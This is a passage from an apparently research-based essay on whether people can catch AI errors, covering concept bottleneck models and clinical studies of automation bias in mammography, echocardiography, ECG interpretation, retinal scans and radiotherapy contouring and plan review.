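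The gains on ImageNet show that corrections can work in large, complex datasets. Mild adjustments to the concept values worked best in that experiment. They may preserve some information that a full replacement would erase, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but argues that some of it is useful. Few datasets name every feature that matters. If a model has to identify reptiles and its list doesn't include "scales", it can't do the job well using only the listed concepts. A complete list would satisfy

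I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

which means that once the concepts are known, the input X adds almost nothing about the answer. When the list is incomplete, a model can be more accurate if it passes on some of the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign if the model also learns to give good answers when people correct its concepts, and proposes including fully corrected concepts in training to achieve this.

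The robot results offer some support. In the second row of the table, the concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test pictures, so no correction could supply the other four. After full correction, the standard model predicted correctly for 77% of the robots with unlisted feet and 92% of the rest. A leakier design, which stores a set of numbers for each concept, scored 85.8% overall before correction and 87.6% afterwards, against 77.6% and 85.7% for the standard model. It didn't beat the ordinary network's 88%. Its numbers contained information about the shape of the unlisted feet, but its predictor made little use of it.

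An overseer who can improve an answer can't necessarily check it. Benign leakage could preserve the benefit of corrections, but a person who found every concept correct still wouldn't know whether the hidden information had led to a wrong answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts never fully explains a prediction, with or without leakage. That is true of the missing features, but a leak-free model's answer at least depends only on what the overseer can see. Whether that is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often people check.

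### Which concepts to check first

Checking every concept can work less well than checking a few, because people make mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. With concepts from the true rule, the model began at 84.5%. It reached 88.6% when the expert checked at most one concept per robot, but 86.0% when the expert checked them all, because the additional checks replaced too many correct values with wrong ones.

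Average accuracy is also a poor guide to who should check a model's concepts. An overseer is little help if they make the same mistakes as the model, however good they are at everything else. A language model was right about roughly 80% of the concepts too, but its corrections did not improve the same model. It was no better than chance at seeing whether a robot had knees, the concept that the encoder most often got wrong. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the language model's corrections helped and the expert's did not.

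The researchers chose what to check by calculating how likely each check was to change the answer. In the sparrow example, finding stripes on the chest would change it, but finding a crest would not, because it would only raise the total from −5 to −1. If the encoder gives a 40% chance of stripes and a 45% chance of a crest, the overseer should check the chest, even though the encoder is less sure about the crest.

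Concepts can also matter in combination. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, approximated a model's predictor with small decision trees and used the trees to choose groups of up to three concepts to check. On bird photographs, choosing concepts this way raised accuracy faster than choosing them at random or by their weights in a simple sum. In a small test on news articles and restaurant reviews, choosing by weights did worse than choosing at random.

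For one review, the original model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to "customer expectations", which the review didn't mention. The tree method put that concept in the first group to check, and correcting it fixed the rating. But the text test used only examples that the model had got wrong, so it didn't measure how often checking would make a right answer wrong. Before any corrections, the trees were also less accurate than the original model, identifying 75.9% of the birds correctly compared with 79.8%.

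These rankings could save an overseer a lot of work, but the method based on likely changes works only if the encoder's probabilities reflect how likely it is to be wrong. If the encoder gave a 1% chance of stripes on a plainly striped chest, checking the chest would seem almost pointless. The method would probably send the overseer elsewhere, or not ask them to check the bird at all.

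## Do clinicians catch wrong AI measurements more often than wrong AI diagnoses?

Most of the people who corrected concepts in those experiments had little training in the task. Clinicians have years of it, and many already work with software that measures and diagnoses, so medicine should be a good place to compare the two designs. But researchers don't seem to have given one group of clinicians a wrong measurement and another group the wrong diagnosis that follows from it, then counted how many in each group noticed. They have planted plenty of wrong diagnoses. For measurements, the evidence is mostly about how often clinicians change the software's values, not how often they catch its errors.

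### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammogram findings on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps determine what happens to the patient next. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

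| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate, if catching an error means replacing the wrong category with the right one. The middle column implies that all three groups had a false alarm rate of 18% to 20%, meaning they changed that share of the correct suggestions. So the most experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, caught over twice as many errors as the least experienced without raising more false alarms.

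These figures imply that the least experienced group graded about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 71%. A radiologist who accepted every AI suggestion would have scored 70%. The least experienced readers did worse than that because they changed many of the AI's correct suggestions and missed most of its errors.

Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison with radiologists reading without the AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% doesn't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to grade anyway. The wrong suggestions probably still influenced the radiologists, since the least experienced were much more likely than the others to follow a suggested category that was too high.

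The screen also offered a heatmap that readers could turn off, according to the illustrations in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. A heatmap can show a radiologist which part of the breast to look at, but not why it belongs in one category rather than the next.

### Marks that show where to look

A more specific mark might be easier to check. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied commercial software that outlines suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained a false finding that was a real error by the software. When using the software, the radiologists had to look at its marks before the original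 images.

| Experience (three readers each) | False findings rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Most | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Only the change in the least experienced group was statistically significant. These three readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings with the software, compared with 9 without it. But they found all of the real aneurysms with the software, compared with 69% without it.

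The marks showed the readers where to look, and everyone had access to the original images, but the least experienced readers lacked the ability to tell an aneurysm from normal anatomy. Half of the false findings were loops in a blood vessel, and the others were small branches or the funnel-shaped openings of branches. Each mark was a diagnosis ("there is an aneurysm here") with a location, so the experiment doesn't show how the readers would have handled a wrong measurement, such as an incorrect width for a real bulge.

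Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up on a finding the AI had marked, for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Clinicians can therefore act on an error they have noticed, and a study that counted only recommended follow-up scans would record that error as missed.

Marks are least useful when the software overlooks something, because there is then no mark to inspect. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists worked in pairs, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with an AI that scored each examination and marked suspicious places.

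With the AI, the share of healthy women the radiologists cleared without recalling them for further tests rose from 67% to 86%, but the share of cancers they detected fell from 81% to 75%. They found 16 cancers with the AI that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. Their overall accuracy still rose from 74% to 80%.

When the radiologists changed their assessments, they nearly always went from suspicious to clear. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that they were more likely to abandon a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as slightly distorted tissue, than when they were distinct, such as calcium deposits. Some changes may have come from the order of the sessions, since the radiologists always used AI in the second one. The AI was also set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it flagged fewer women than the radiologists did in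 a group where half had cancer.

An eye-tracking experiment suggests one way this happens. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancer cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A display of intermediate measurements would have the same weakness if it showed them only for places the AI flagged as suspicious.

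AI can still improve screening overall. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, without lowering the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared. The review rates the evidence of harm from wrong advice as weaker, because it comes from single studies or limited designs. Both findings can be true, because a good AI is seldom wrong and experimenters have to make it wrong more often than usual to study the effects of its errors.

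### Outlines that cardiologists could redraw

Sánchez contrasts AI advice with older instruments, such as laboratory analysers, which supply data for the clinician to interpret. Software that traces the heart on ultrasound scans is partly like these instruments. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) describes the largest test of how cardiologists treat this software's output, a blinded randomised trial from 2023 with 3,495 scans.

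For each scan, either an AI or a sonographer (a specialist who takes and measures ultrasound images) traced the left ventricle. A cardiologist then reviewed the full scan with the tracing, without being told whether the AI or the sonographer had made it, and could accept or adjust the tracing. The AI was based on the design of EchoNet-Dynamic, in which correcting the tracing wouldn't change the ejection fraction. In the trial, however, the hospital's reporting software recalculated the ejection fraction whenever a cardiologist adjusted the tracing.

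| | AI traced first | Sonographer traced first |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction changed at all | 63.2% of scans | 69.4% |
| Changed by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Changed across the 35% cut-off for considering an implanted defibrillator | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Average size of change | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Average distance between the final value and an earlier cardiologist's | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |
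| Cardiologist's median time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

The cardiologists usually couldn't tell which tracings came from the AI. They guessed correctly for 32% of scans and wrongly for 24%, and said they weren't sure for the rest. Their attitudes toward AI therefore can't explain much of the difference between 16.8% and 27.2%. Most likely, the cardiologists thought the AI's tracings looked better than the sonographers'.

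That is useful evidence about the AI's quality, but it doesn't give a catch rate. Nobody planted errors, so nobody knows how many of the AI's values were wrong. If e is the share of values that are wrong, k the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share changed = e × k + (1 − e) × f

The trial could report the same percentage of changed scans whether cardiologists did an excellent or a poor job of checking the AI's measurements. If the AI is badly wrong in 20% of scans, and the cardiologists correct 80% of those errors and needlessly change 1% of the other values, they change 16.8% of the scans. If the AI is badly wrong in 40% of scans, and they correct only 30% of those errors and needlessly change 8% of the other values, they also change 16.8%.

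Cardiologists in the trial may have anchored on the starting value, meaning they corrected it too little. Their final values were much closer to it than to an earlier reading of the same scan, which another cardiologist had made in ordinary practice. When the starting value came from the AI, the final value was on average 2.8 points from it and 6.3 points from the earlier reading. When it came from a sonographer, the distances were 3.8 and 7.2 points.

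Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so could other factors. A cardiologist who adjusts an existing outline keeps the same video and heartbeat, while a colleague who starts afresh may pick different ones. The starting values may also have been more accurate than the earlier readings. To separate these explanations, researchers could give cardiologists the same scan with the outline drawn too large for some and too small for others. If their final values differed in the same direction as the starting outlines, the outlines must have influenced them.

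Having to open and edit the outline also seems to be less of an obstacle here than in the concept experiments, where about a third of people never changed anything. The cardiologists changed the value in almost two-thirds of the AI's scans. But most of those changes were small, and cardiologists who habitually tidy borders could make many edits without catching many serious errors.

### How far the measurements stray

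We can estimate how many errors there are to catch from how often automated values disagree with expert ones. Dembi, Patankar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Continuous Quantification of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, reviewed 108 studies of software that measures the ejection fraction. In the typical study, the software had an average error of 4.9 points and little tendency to read too high or too low.

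The software agreed less closely with the reference reading for individual patients. Researchers describe the spread with 95% limits of agreement, the range that should contain 95% of the differences between the two readings. In the typical study, this range went from about 13 points too low to 13 points too high. So if the software reports 45%, the reference reading could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 58%, which covers both "reduced" and "preserved" heart failure. The limits were within 10 points either way in only 10 of the 66 studies that reported them.

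Roberts, Sanyaolu and colleagues (2025) pooled a smaller set of studies in *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function* and found nearly the same limits, from −13.4 to +12.7 points. They warn that differences of this size could move patients across the cut-offs that doctors use to choose treatments.

If the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, limits 26 points apart correspond to a standard deviation of 26/3.92, or 6.6 points. The software would differ from the reference by more than 5 points in about 45% of scans, by more than 10 in about 13%, and by more than 15 in about 2%. In the blinded trial, cardiologists changed the AI's value by more than 5 points in only 16.8% of scans. This lower rate may mean that the AI in that trial was better than average, but it could also mean that cardiologists leave many moderate disagreements uncorrected.

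They may be right to do so. Dembi and colleagues point out that the disagreement includes the human reader's errors as well as the software's. A 5-point difference would be a poor choice of planted error because two competent readers often differ by that much, and a cardiologist who accepted it might be showing good judgment. A 15-point error, like the one in the running example, is large enough to count as wrong, but an experiment that planted many of them would be testing a situation that cardiologists rarely see.

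The review also compared software that traces the heart before calculating ejection fraction with software that estimates it directly from video. The typical average error was 5.1 points for the tracing software and 4.4 for the direct software. But most results for the direct software came from tests on public datasets that also supplied its training data, so the difference may have nothing to do with the design.

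Sometimes the software reports that it can't measure a scan. Only 27 of the 108 studies gave its success rate, which was typically 96% but ranged from 51% to 100%. The usual reasons for failure were poor images or missing views. Heo and colleagues describe one study of handheld scanners in which fully automated software could report an ejection fraction for only 61% of scans.

When the software rejects a scan, this can help oversight because the scan goes to a person without anyone having to notice an error. How much it helps depends on whether the software rejects the scans it would have measured badly. Published accuracy also looks better than it would be in a busy clinic, because many studies calculated agreement only for scans the software could measure, and 28 studies excluded poor images beforehand.

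When the software does give a number, an error in it is rarely obvious. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, calls such errors "plausible-looking, and therefore dangerous", and advises sonographers to check that the software has placed its measuring points on the right anatomy and chosen the right moment in the heartbeat. Heo and colleagues say cardiologists can also check labelled views of the heart and warnings about image quality.

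### A number and a diagnosis on the same printout

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines print measured intervals together with a proposed diagnosis, so doctors routinely receive both kinds of output at once.

Wrong printed diagnoses mislead some doctors. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation* (2017), 30 doctors training in cardiology and other specialties interpreted 100 ECGs, first without help and later with a single proposed diagnosis that was wrong half the time. They were more accurate with correct proposals than without help, and substantially less accurate with wrong ones. The mammography experiment had no such comparison with unaided readings.

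*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the records of 988 Swedish primary-care patients whose ECG machine had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of these errors uncorrected, so they caught at most 60%, and 12 patients received blood-thinning treatment they didn't need. The errors were the software's own, made in real clinics, and nobody had warned the doctors to look for them.

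A wrong computer diagnosis can also affect treatment without changing how a doctor reads the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 junior doctors a short case and an ECG, with or without a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation had no detectable effect on how the doctors read the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others.

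The difference remained among doctors who had read the ECG in the same way. Of those who thought it showed ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, 54% recommended the procedure if they had seen the wrong interpretation and 25% if they hadn't. Southern and Arnsten used only one ECG, so the effect may be larger or smaller with others. Still, an experimenter who asked doctors only what the ECG showed would have concluded that the error did no harm, so a comparison of measurements and diagnoses would also need to ask what treatment they would choose.

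The measured intervals are wrong too, and one of them, the QT interval, shows how hard a number can be to check. It runs from the start of the main spike in each heartbeat to the end of the T wave, a rounded bump that follows. A long QT interval can lead to dangerous heart rhythms. Because the interval varies with heart rate, the machine corrects it, commonly with Bazett's formula:

QTc = QT / √RR

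where RR is the time between beats in seconds. Suppose the true QT is 360 milliseconds and RR is 0.64 seconds, so the QTc is 360/0.8, or 450. If the machine places the end of the T wave 40 milliseconds too late, it measures 400 and reports a QTc of 500. The correction has turned a 40-millisecond error into a 50-millisecond one, and a normal value into an alarming one.

*Prevalence and predictors of false positive QTc prolongation by the automated measurement* (Alqarawi and Allwaim, 2024) compared machine values with a doctor's manual measurements on 567 ECGs. The machine put 78 over the cut-off for a long QT, but only 25 were over it by the manual measurement. The machine was much more reliable below the cut-off, missing 4 long intervals in 489. Some of the disagreement arose because the doctor used a different rule to locate the end of the T wave and adjusted for wide spikes, which the machine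 didn't.

The machine often left "prolonged QT" off the printed diagnosis although its measurement was over the cut-off, so its two outputs contradicted each other. A doctor would then see either no problem or a dangerous one, depending on which output they read. The omissions didn't help identify wrong measurements, because the measurement was wrong about as often when the machine omitted the diagnosis as when it printed it.

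To check a QT measurement, a doctor has to find the end of the T wave on the trace. The trace contains all the evidence, but many doctors can't use it, so for them the measurement is no easier to check than the diagnosis. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a study by Viskin and colleagues in which most doctors, including many cardiologists, couldn't correctly identify a long QT.

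Doctors may also have less reason to check measurements than diagnoses. In Emergency Medicine Cases, an educational site, the ECG specialist Dr Grauer advises experts to spend little time on the machine's intervals, because they are usually accurate, and to go through its diagnostic statements one by one. That is sensible if time is short and the intervals are more reliable, but the rare wrong interval then gets less attention. On another ECG teaching site, Meyers describes a case in which the computer missed a very long QT interval, and a commentary there blames the clinician for trusting the machine's measurement.

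By contrast, most of the clinicians interviewed in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said they didn't trust the printed diagnoses, and some had learned as students to ignore them. But doctors accept many wrong diagnoses in experiments and in the Swedish clinics, so their stated distrust is a weak guide to their behaviour. Still, if they do trust measurements more, they could catch wrong diagnoses more often than wrong measurements, even though the measurements are closer to the evidence.

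Hospital records can't settle this, for the same reason as the heart-scan trial. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, found that doctors changed the wording of 31.3% of 159,630 automated reports. They deleted terms related to ischaemia from 39.4% of the reports that contained them, and terms for measurements and patterns from 21.9%. Measurement and pattern terms may be right more often, or doctors may check them less closely. These terms are also phrases such as "prolonged QT interval", and the study didn't track corrections to the intervals themselves.

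Doctors added "prolonged QT interval" to 2,565 reports, more than any other term. They may have measured the trace and caught an omission. But this hospital and the one in Alqarawi and Allwaim's study used the same family of ECG software, which often omits the diagnosis even when its own QT measurement is high. Some doctors may have added the diagnosis because of that measurement, without checking it. If the measurement was wrong, their edit made the report worse, and it would be a mistake to count it as a caught error.

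The share of reports that doctors changed fell from 42.2% in 2011 and 2012 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that newer versions of the software needed less correction, but the share would also have fallen if doctors had started deferring to the software more.

The missing experiment could conveniently use an ECG. One group of doctors could see a false QTc of 500 ms with no diagnosis, a second could see only the false diagnosis "prolonged QT interval", and a third could see both. All three groups would also see the same trace and decide whether to prescribe a drug that can lengthen the QT interval. A fourth group with the trace alone would show how many doctors can recognise a normal interval without help.

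### A tissue map before the diagnosis

The eye-scan system that Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google DeepMind published in 2018 separates the two outputs more fully than the systems for heart scans or ECGs do. Its first network turns the scan into a three-dimensional map of the retina that labels the normal layers, pockets of fluid and other signs of disease. Its second network receives only this map, not the scan.

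A clinician can therefore check the map against the scan, for example to see whether the software has labelled a shadow as fluid. The system also runs several copies of the first network, and their maps can differ where the scan is ambiguous. These differences show the clinician which regions have more than one plausible reading, which a single confidence figure for the diagnosis wouldn't show.

The separation made one kind of error easier to trace and repair. When the researchers tried the system on a different make of scanner, it got nearly half of the referrals wrong. They retrained only the first network, on maps for the new scanner, and the error rate fell below 4%. They didn't need to change the second network because fluid means the same thing whichever scanner records it. But engineers made this repair using labelled data, which a clinician faced with one bad scan couldn't do.

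The main evaluation compared the system's referrals with those of eight eye specialists and optometrists. It didn't test whether clinicians who saw the map caught more of the system's mistakes than clinicians who saw only the referral. Checking the map could also take a while, because a clinician has to inspect many slices of the scan.

### What US law requires

American law makes the clinician's ability to check software a legal test, but applies it to only some products. A 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

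1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

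Software that reads mammograms, heart scans, ECGs or retinal scans fails the first condition, so it counts as a device however easy its output is to check. A program that displays the outline of the ventricle is treated the same as one that displays only the word "reduced". Such products are common. Elnaeem notes that the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025, with radiology the largest group.

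The fourth condition matters for software that uses information already in the patient's record. Suppose a program reads an ejection fraction of 40% in the record and recommends a drug for reduced ejection fraction. If it shows the number, the cut-off and the guideline, a doctor can review the basis for the recommendation, and the program may qualify for the exemption. But the doctor could follow every step and still prescribe the wrong drug if the 40% came from a badly traced outline that the program never displays.

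## How well do radiotherapy staff correct AI contours and plans?

Radiotherapy staff normally see both the contours drawn on a patient's scan and the treatment plan that software produces from them. Before treatment, a clinic takes a CT scan, and someone draws contours around the organs to protect and around the clinical target volume, which is the tumour plus nearby tissue where cancer cells may have spread. Staff enlarge this volume by a safety margin, often several millimetres, because organs move and patients don't lie in exactly the same position each time. Planning software then finds beams that give the enlarged volume enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. Finally, an oncologist and a medical physicist review the plan.

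Software can now do nearly all of this. Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, compared full automation with the standard workflow in Heidelberg. Automation cut preparation time from 87 minutes to about 9, and the results were clinically acceptable for 19 of the 22 patients (86%). Physician review remained compulsory, and it was still needed because the results for the other three patients were not acceptable.

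Contours should be close to the best case for showing people measurements, because a contour lies directly on the scan, a physician can redraw it with a brush tool, and the rest of the plan depends on it. If seeing a measurement were enough to make people good at catching errors, staff should be good at catching errors in contours.

### One scan, two outlines

In online adaptive radiotherapy, the clinic takes a new scan at each session, software moves the target outline to fit that day's anatomy, and a physician corrects it before treatment. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 physicians make this correction for bladder cancer. Two algorithms each moved the target outline from an earlier scan to a later one, guided by AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum. The researchers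 picked 13 stretches of outline where the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and a nearby landmark, such as bone, showed the right position. For each stretch, they called the outline further from that position the worse one.

Each physician corrected both versions in separate sessions. They could see the earlier scan and its outline, but did not know which algorithm had produced each version. In 119 of the 169 comparisons, the physicians changed the worse outline more, so they often seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But in 151 of the 169 (89.4%), the worse outline was still worse after correction.

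On average, physicians left about 70% of the original error uncorrected, so an outline that began 7 mm from the right position would end up about 4.9 mm away. The best physician left 43% of the error, and one left essentially all of it. Physicians with at least two years of contouring experience did moderately better than those with less.

The heart-scan trial lacked this comparison. The same physician looked at the same scan twice, with different starting outlines, and usually produced different final outlines, so the starting outline must have influenced the result. The experiment doesn't show how accurate the physicians would have been without a starting outline, because nobody drew the target from scratch. The 70% figure also doesn't show whether they moved most outlines part of the way or fixed some completely and left others untouched.

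Combining the outlines of all 13 physicians into a consensus still left about 62% of the error, which was not significantly better than the average for individual physicians. Averaging cancels out the physicians' personal differences but not the influence of the wrong outline they all started from.

Guberina and colleagues also calculated how the leftover errors would affect the dose. With a 3 mm safety margin, 38% of the areas that one algorithm had wrongly left out of the target would have received less than 95% of the prescribed dose, by a measure that gives heavy weight to cold spots. After the physicians' corrections, this fell to 23%. Margins of 5 mm and 7 mm reduced it further, to 15% and 8%. The researchers conclude that the safety margin should allow for errors that physicians don't correct. A wider margin helps protect the patient from those errors, but it also irradiates more healthy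 tissue, which adaptive radiotherapy is meant to avoid.

These results come from one hospital and cover difficult parts of the outline. Over the rest of the outline, the two algorithms differed by a median of only 1.83 mm. The areas still missing after correction were also small, typically 1.4% of the target's volume, and the errors would partly average out over a course of treatment if they fell in different places at each session.

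### Closer agreement, lower accuracy

Researchers often judge contouring software by whether it makes physicians agree more. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, measured accuracy as well. Two experienced oncologists drew contours by hand and, two months later, corrected AI contours for the same patients. A panel of three experts drew reference contours. To compare any two outlines, the researchers used the Dice coefficient:

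Dice = 2 × volume inside both outlines / (volume of the first + volume of the second)

A value of 1 means that the outlines are identical, and 0 means that they don't overlap.

| Prostate target | Drawn by hand | AI outline after correction |
|---|---|---|
| First oncologist compared with second | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist compared with reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist compared with reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |

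The AI's uncorrected outlines scored 0.74 against the reference, so the corrections improved them. But both oncologists had been significantly more accurate when they drew the outlines by hand, even though they agreed with each other much more when they corrected the AI's.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each oncologist finishes 70% of the way from their own view to the AI's line, in keeping with the bladder experiment:

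final border = 0.3 × own view + 0.7 × AI's border

Suppose the true border is at 0 mm, and two oncologists working alone would place it at +2 mm and −2 mm. With AI, each moves 70% of the way from their own border to the AI's. If the AI places the border at +8 mm, they finish at +6.2 mm and +5.0 mm. They are now 1.2 mm apart instead of 4 mm, but each is at least 5 mm from the true border instead of 2 mm. If the AI is exactly right, they finish at +0.6 mm and −0.6 mm, which is also 1.2 mm apart. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that their contours are accurate, because anchoring to the same wrong AI border can produce the same agreement.

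Some studies measure agreement between clinicians without using a reference contour. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a systematic review, lists one in which two oncologists corrected AI contours for 20 prostate patients. *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* is more reassuring because it compared organ outlines with a reference and found good agreement for most of them. Contouring a head and neck case by hand took a median of 55 minutes, while correcting the AI's version took 17. Contours also varied less between physicians, which the paper attributes to their common starting outline.

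Even a comparison with a reference can miss a local error. *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer* notes that overlap scores for a whole structure are not very sensitive to local differences. An outline that left out a region making up 1.4% of the structure's volume, but was otherwise perfect, would still have a Dice coefficient of 0.993.

Arjmandi and colleagues found this loss of accuracy in contours of the prostate target and, for one of the oncologists, the rectum, but not in those of the bladder or the tops of the thigh bones, which have clear borders. A clinical target volume is especially hard to check because it can include tissue with microscopic spread that no scan shows.

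The oncologists may also have decided that the AI's outlines were good enough. Arjmandi and colleagues raise this possibility and point out that when they made a new treatment plan for each outline, all the plans met the hospital's criteria. However, they appear to have scored each plan against its own outline, so a plan could pass and still miss part of the true target. To find out whether the errors mattered, one would have to calculate the dose that the plan for the corrected outline gives to the reference target.

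*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas-based segmentation tool*, which tested an older kind of software, also provides some evidence against a large anchoring effect. Oncologists judged whether outlines of 96 structures were acceptable when drawn by hand and when edited from an automatic outline. They accepted only the edited version for eight structures and only the hand-drawn version for four, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). But "acceptable" is a coarse standard, and an outline that is a few millimetres out in one place might well meet it.

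### When the reviewer thinks someone else is checking

AI contouring also changes who checks the contours. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026) collected data on 626 patients from eight English radiotherapy departments. Oncologists reviewed all the hand-drawn organ contours but were the first to review only 38% of the AI contours. Dosimetrists, who plan the radiation dose, were the first to review 43%, the largest share. The first reviewers judged that 15.9% of the AI contour sets needed no edits and 64.4% needed only minor ones.

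As in the heart-scan trial, such figures don't show what share of the AI's errors people caught. Frequent editing also doesn't prove that people judged independently. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, found that people accepted only 24% of an AI's suggested segments unchanged, but cautions that they may still have been adjusting the AI's structure instead of forming their own.

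In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) deliberately deleted ten slices from the target outline of a patient with cervical cancer, leaving gaps that anyone scrolling through the scan could find. After fixing a display fault discovered during the first review, they tested three more physicists, none of whom noticed the gaps.

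The physicists' explanations were mostly about their workflow and role, not their ability to see errors. They had to upload files and match organ names before approving the contours, so many saw the approval as a step to get through rather than a safety check. Some also said that contouring wasn't their job and that they didn't feel comfortable questioning the software or the physician. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning-based auto-segmentation software* describes missing slices at the borders of a structure as "straightforward to correct", which is true only if someone notices them.

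### A good plan for the wrong target

Full automation would remove the manual checks between steps and leave one review at the end. De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, asked teams at eight European centres to rate the risks of such a system. The teams considered the final review the riskiest step, closely followed by automatic contouring. De Kerf and colleagues argue that reviewers most need to catch "mid-level" errors, because large errors are easy to see and very small ones do little harm. These ratings are expert opinions about a hypothetical system, but a later experiment tested such a review.

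*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. The PTV, or planning target volume, is the target plus a safety margin. A user enters the prescription and the margins, and the software draws the contours and plans the treatment. The researchers made plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five, three with the wrong margin, one with the wrong prescription and one with both. These errors imitated mistakes by clinic staff, so the experiment doesn't show how well people catch an AI's own mistakes.

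Five physicists reviewed the finished plans. They had the standard instructions, with the correct margins, but not the form containing the values that the user had entered. For the prostate, the margin should have been 4 mm at the back and 6 mm in other directions, but in the four faulty plans it was 3 mm all round. The published percentages imply these results:

| Physicist | Wrong margins found | Correct margins flagged as wrong |
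|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| Second | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 |
| Third | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 |
| Fourth | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |
| Fifth | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |

Court and colleagues report that the first three physicists left alone 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct margins (their specificity). The other two didn't comment on margins at all. Across all five, the physicists caught 60% of the wrong margins, but only 12 of their 43 flags were right. The first physicist flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and flagging that many at random would catch all four wrong ones 63% of the time. Flagging ten at random, as many as the third physicist flagged, would catch all four only about 4% of the time, so the third physicist's result probably reflects some real ability to tell the plans apart. In a clinic, wrong margins would be much rarer than one in five, so an even larger share of the flags would be false.

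Although a margin is simple to state, it is hard to measure in a finished plan because it surrounds a three-dimensional shape. Two of the physicists used a measuring tool, and the third recreated the margin in other planning software. Different programs enlarge the same shape slightly differently, and Court and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect agreement to within 1 mm. The planted errors were only 1 to 3 mm, so the check was hardly precise enough to detect them.

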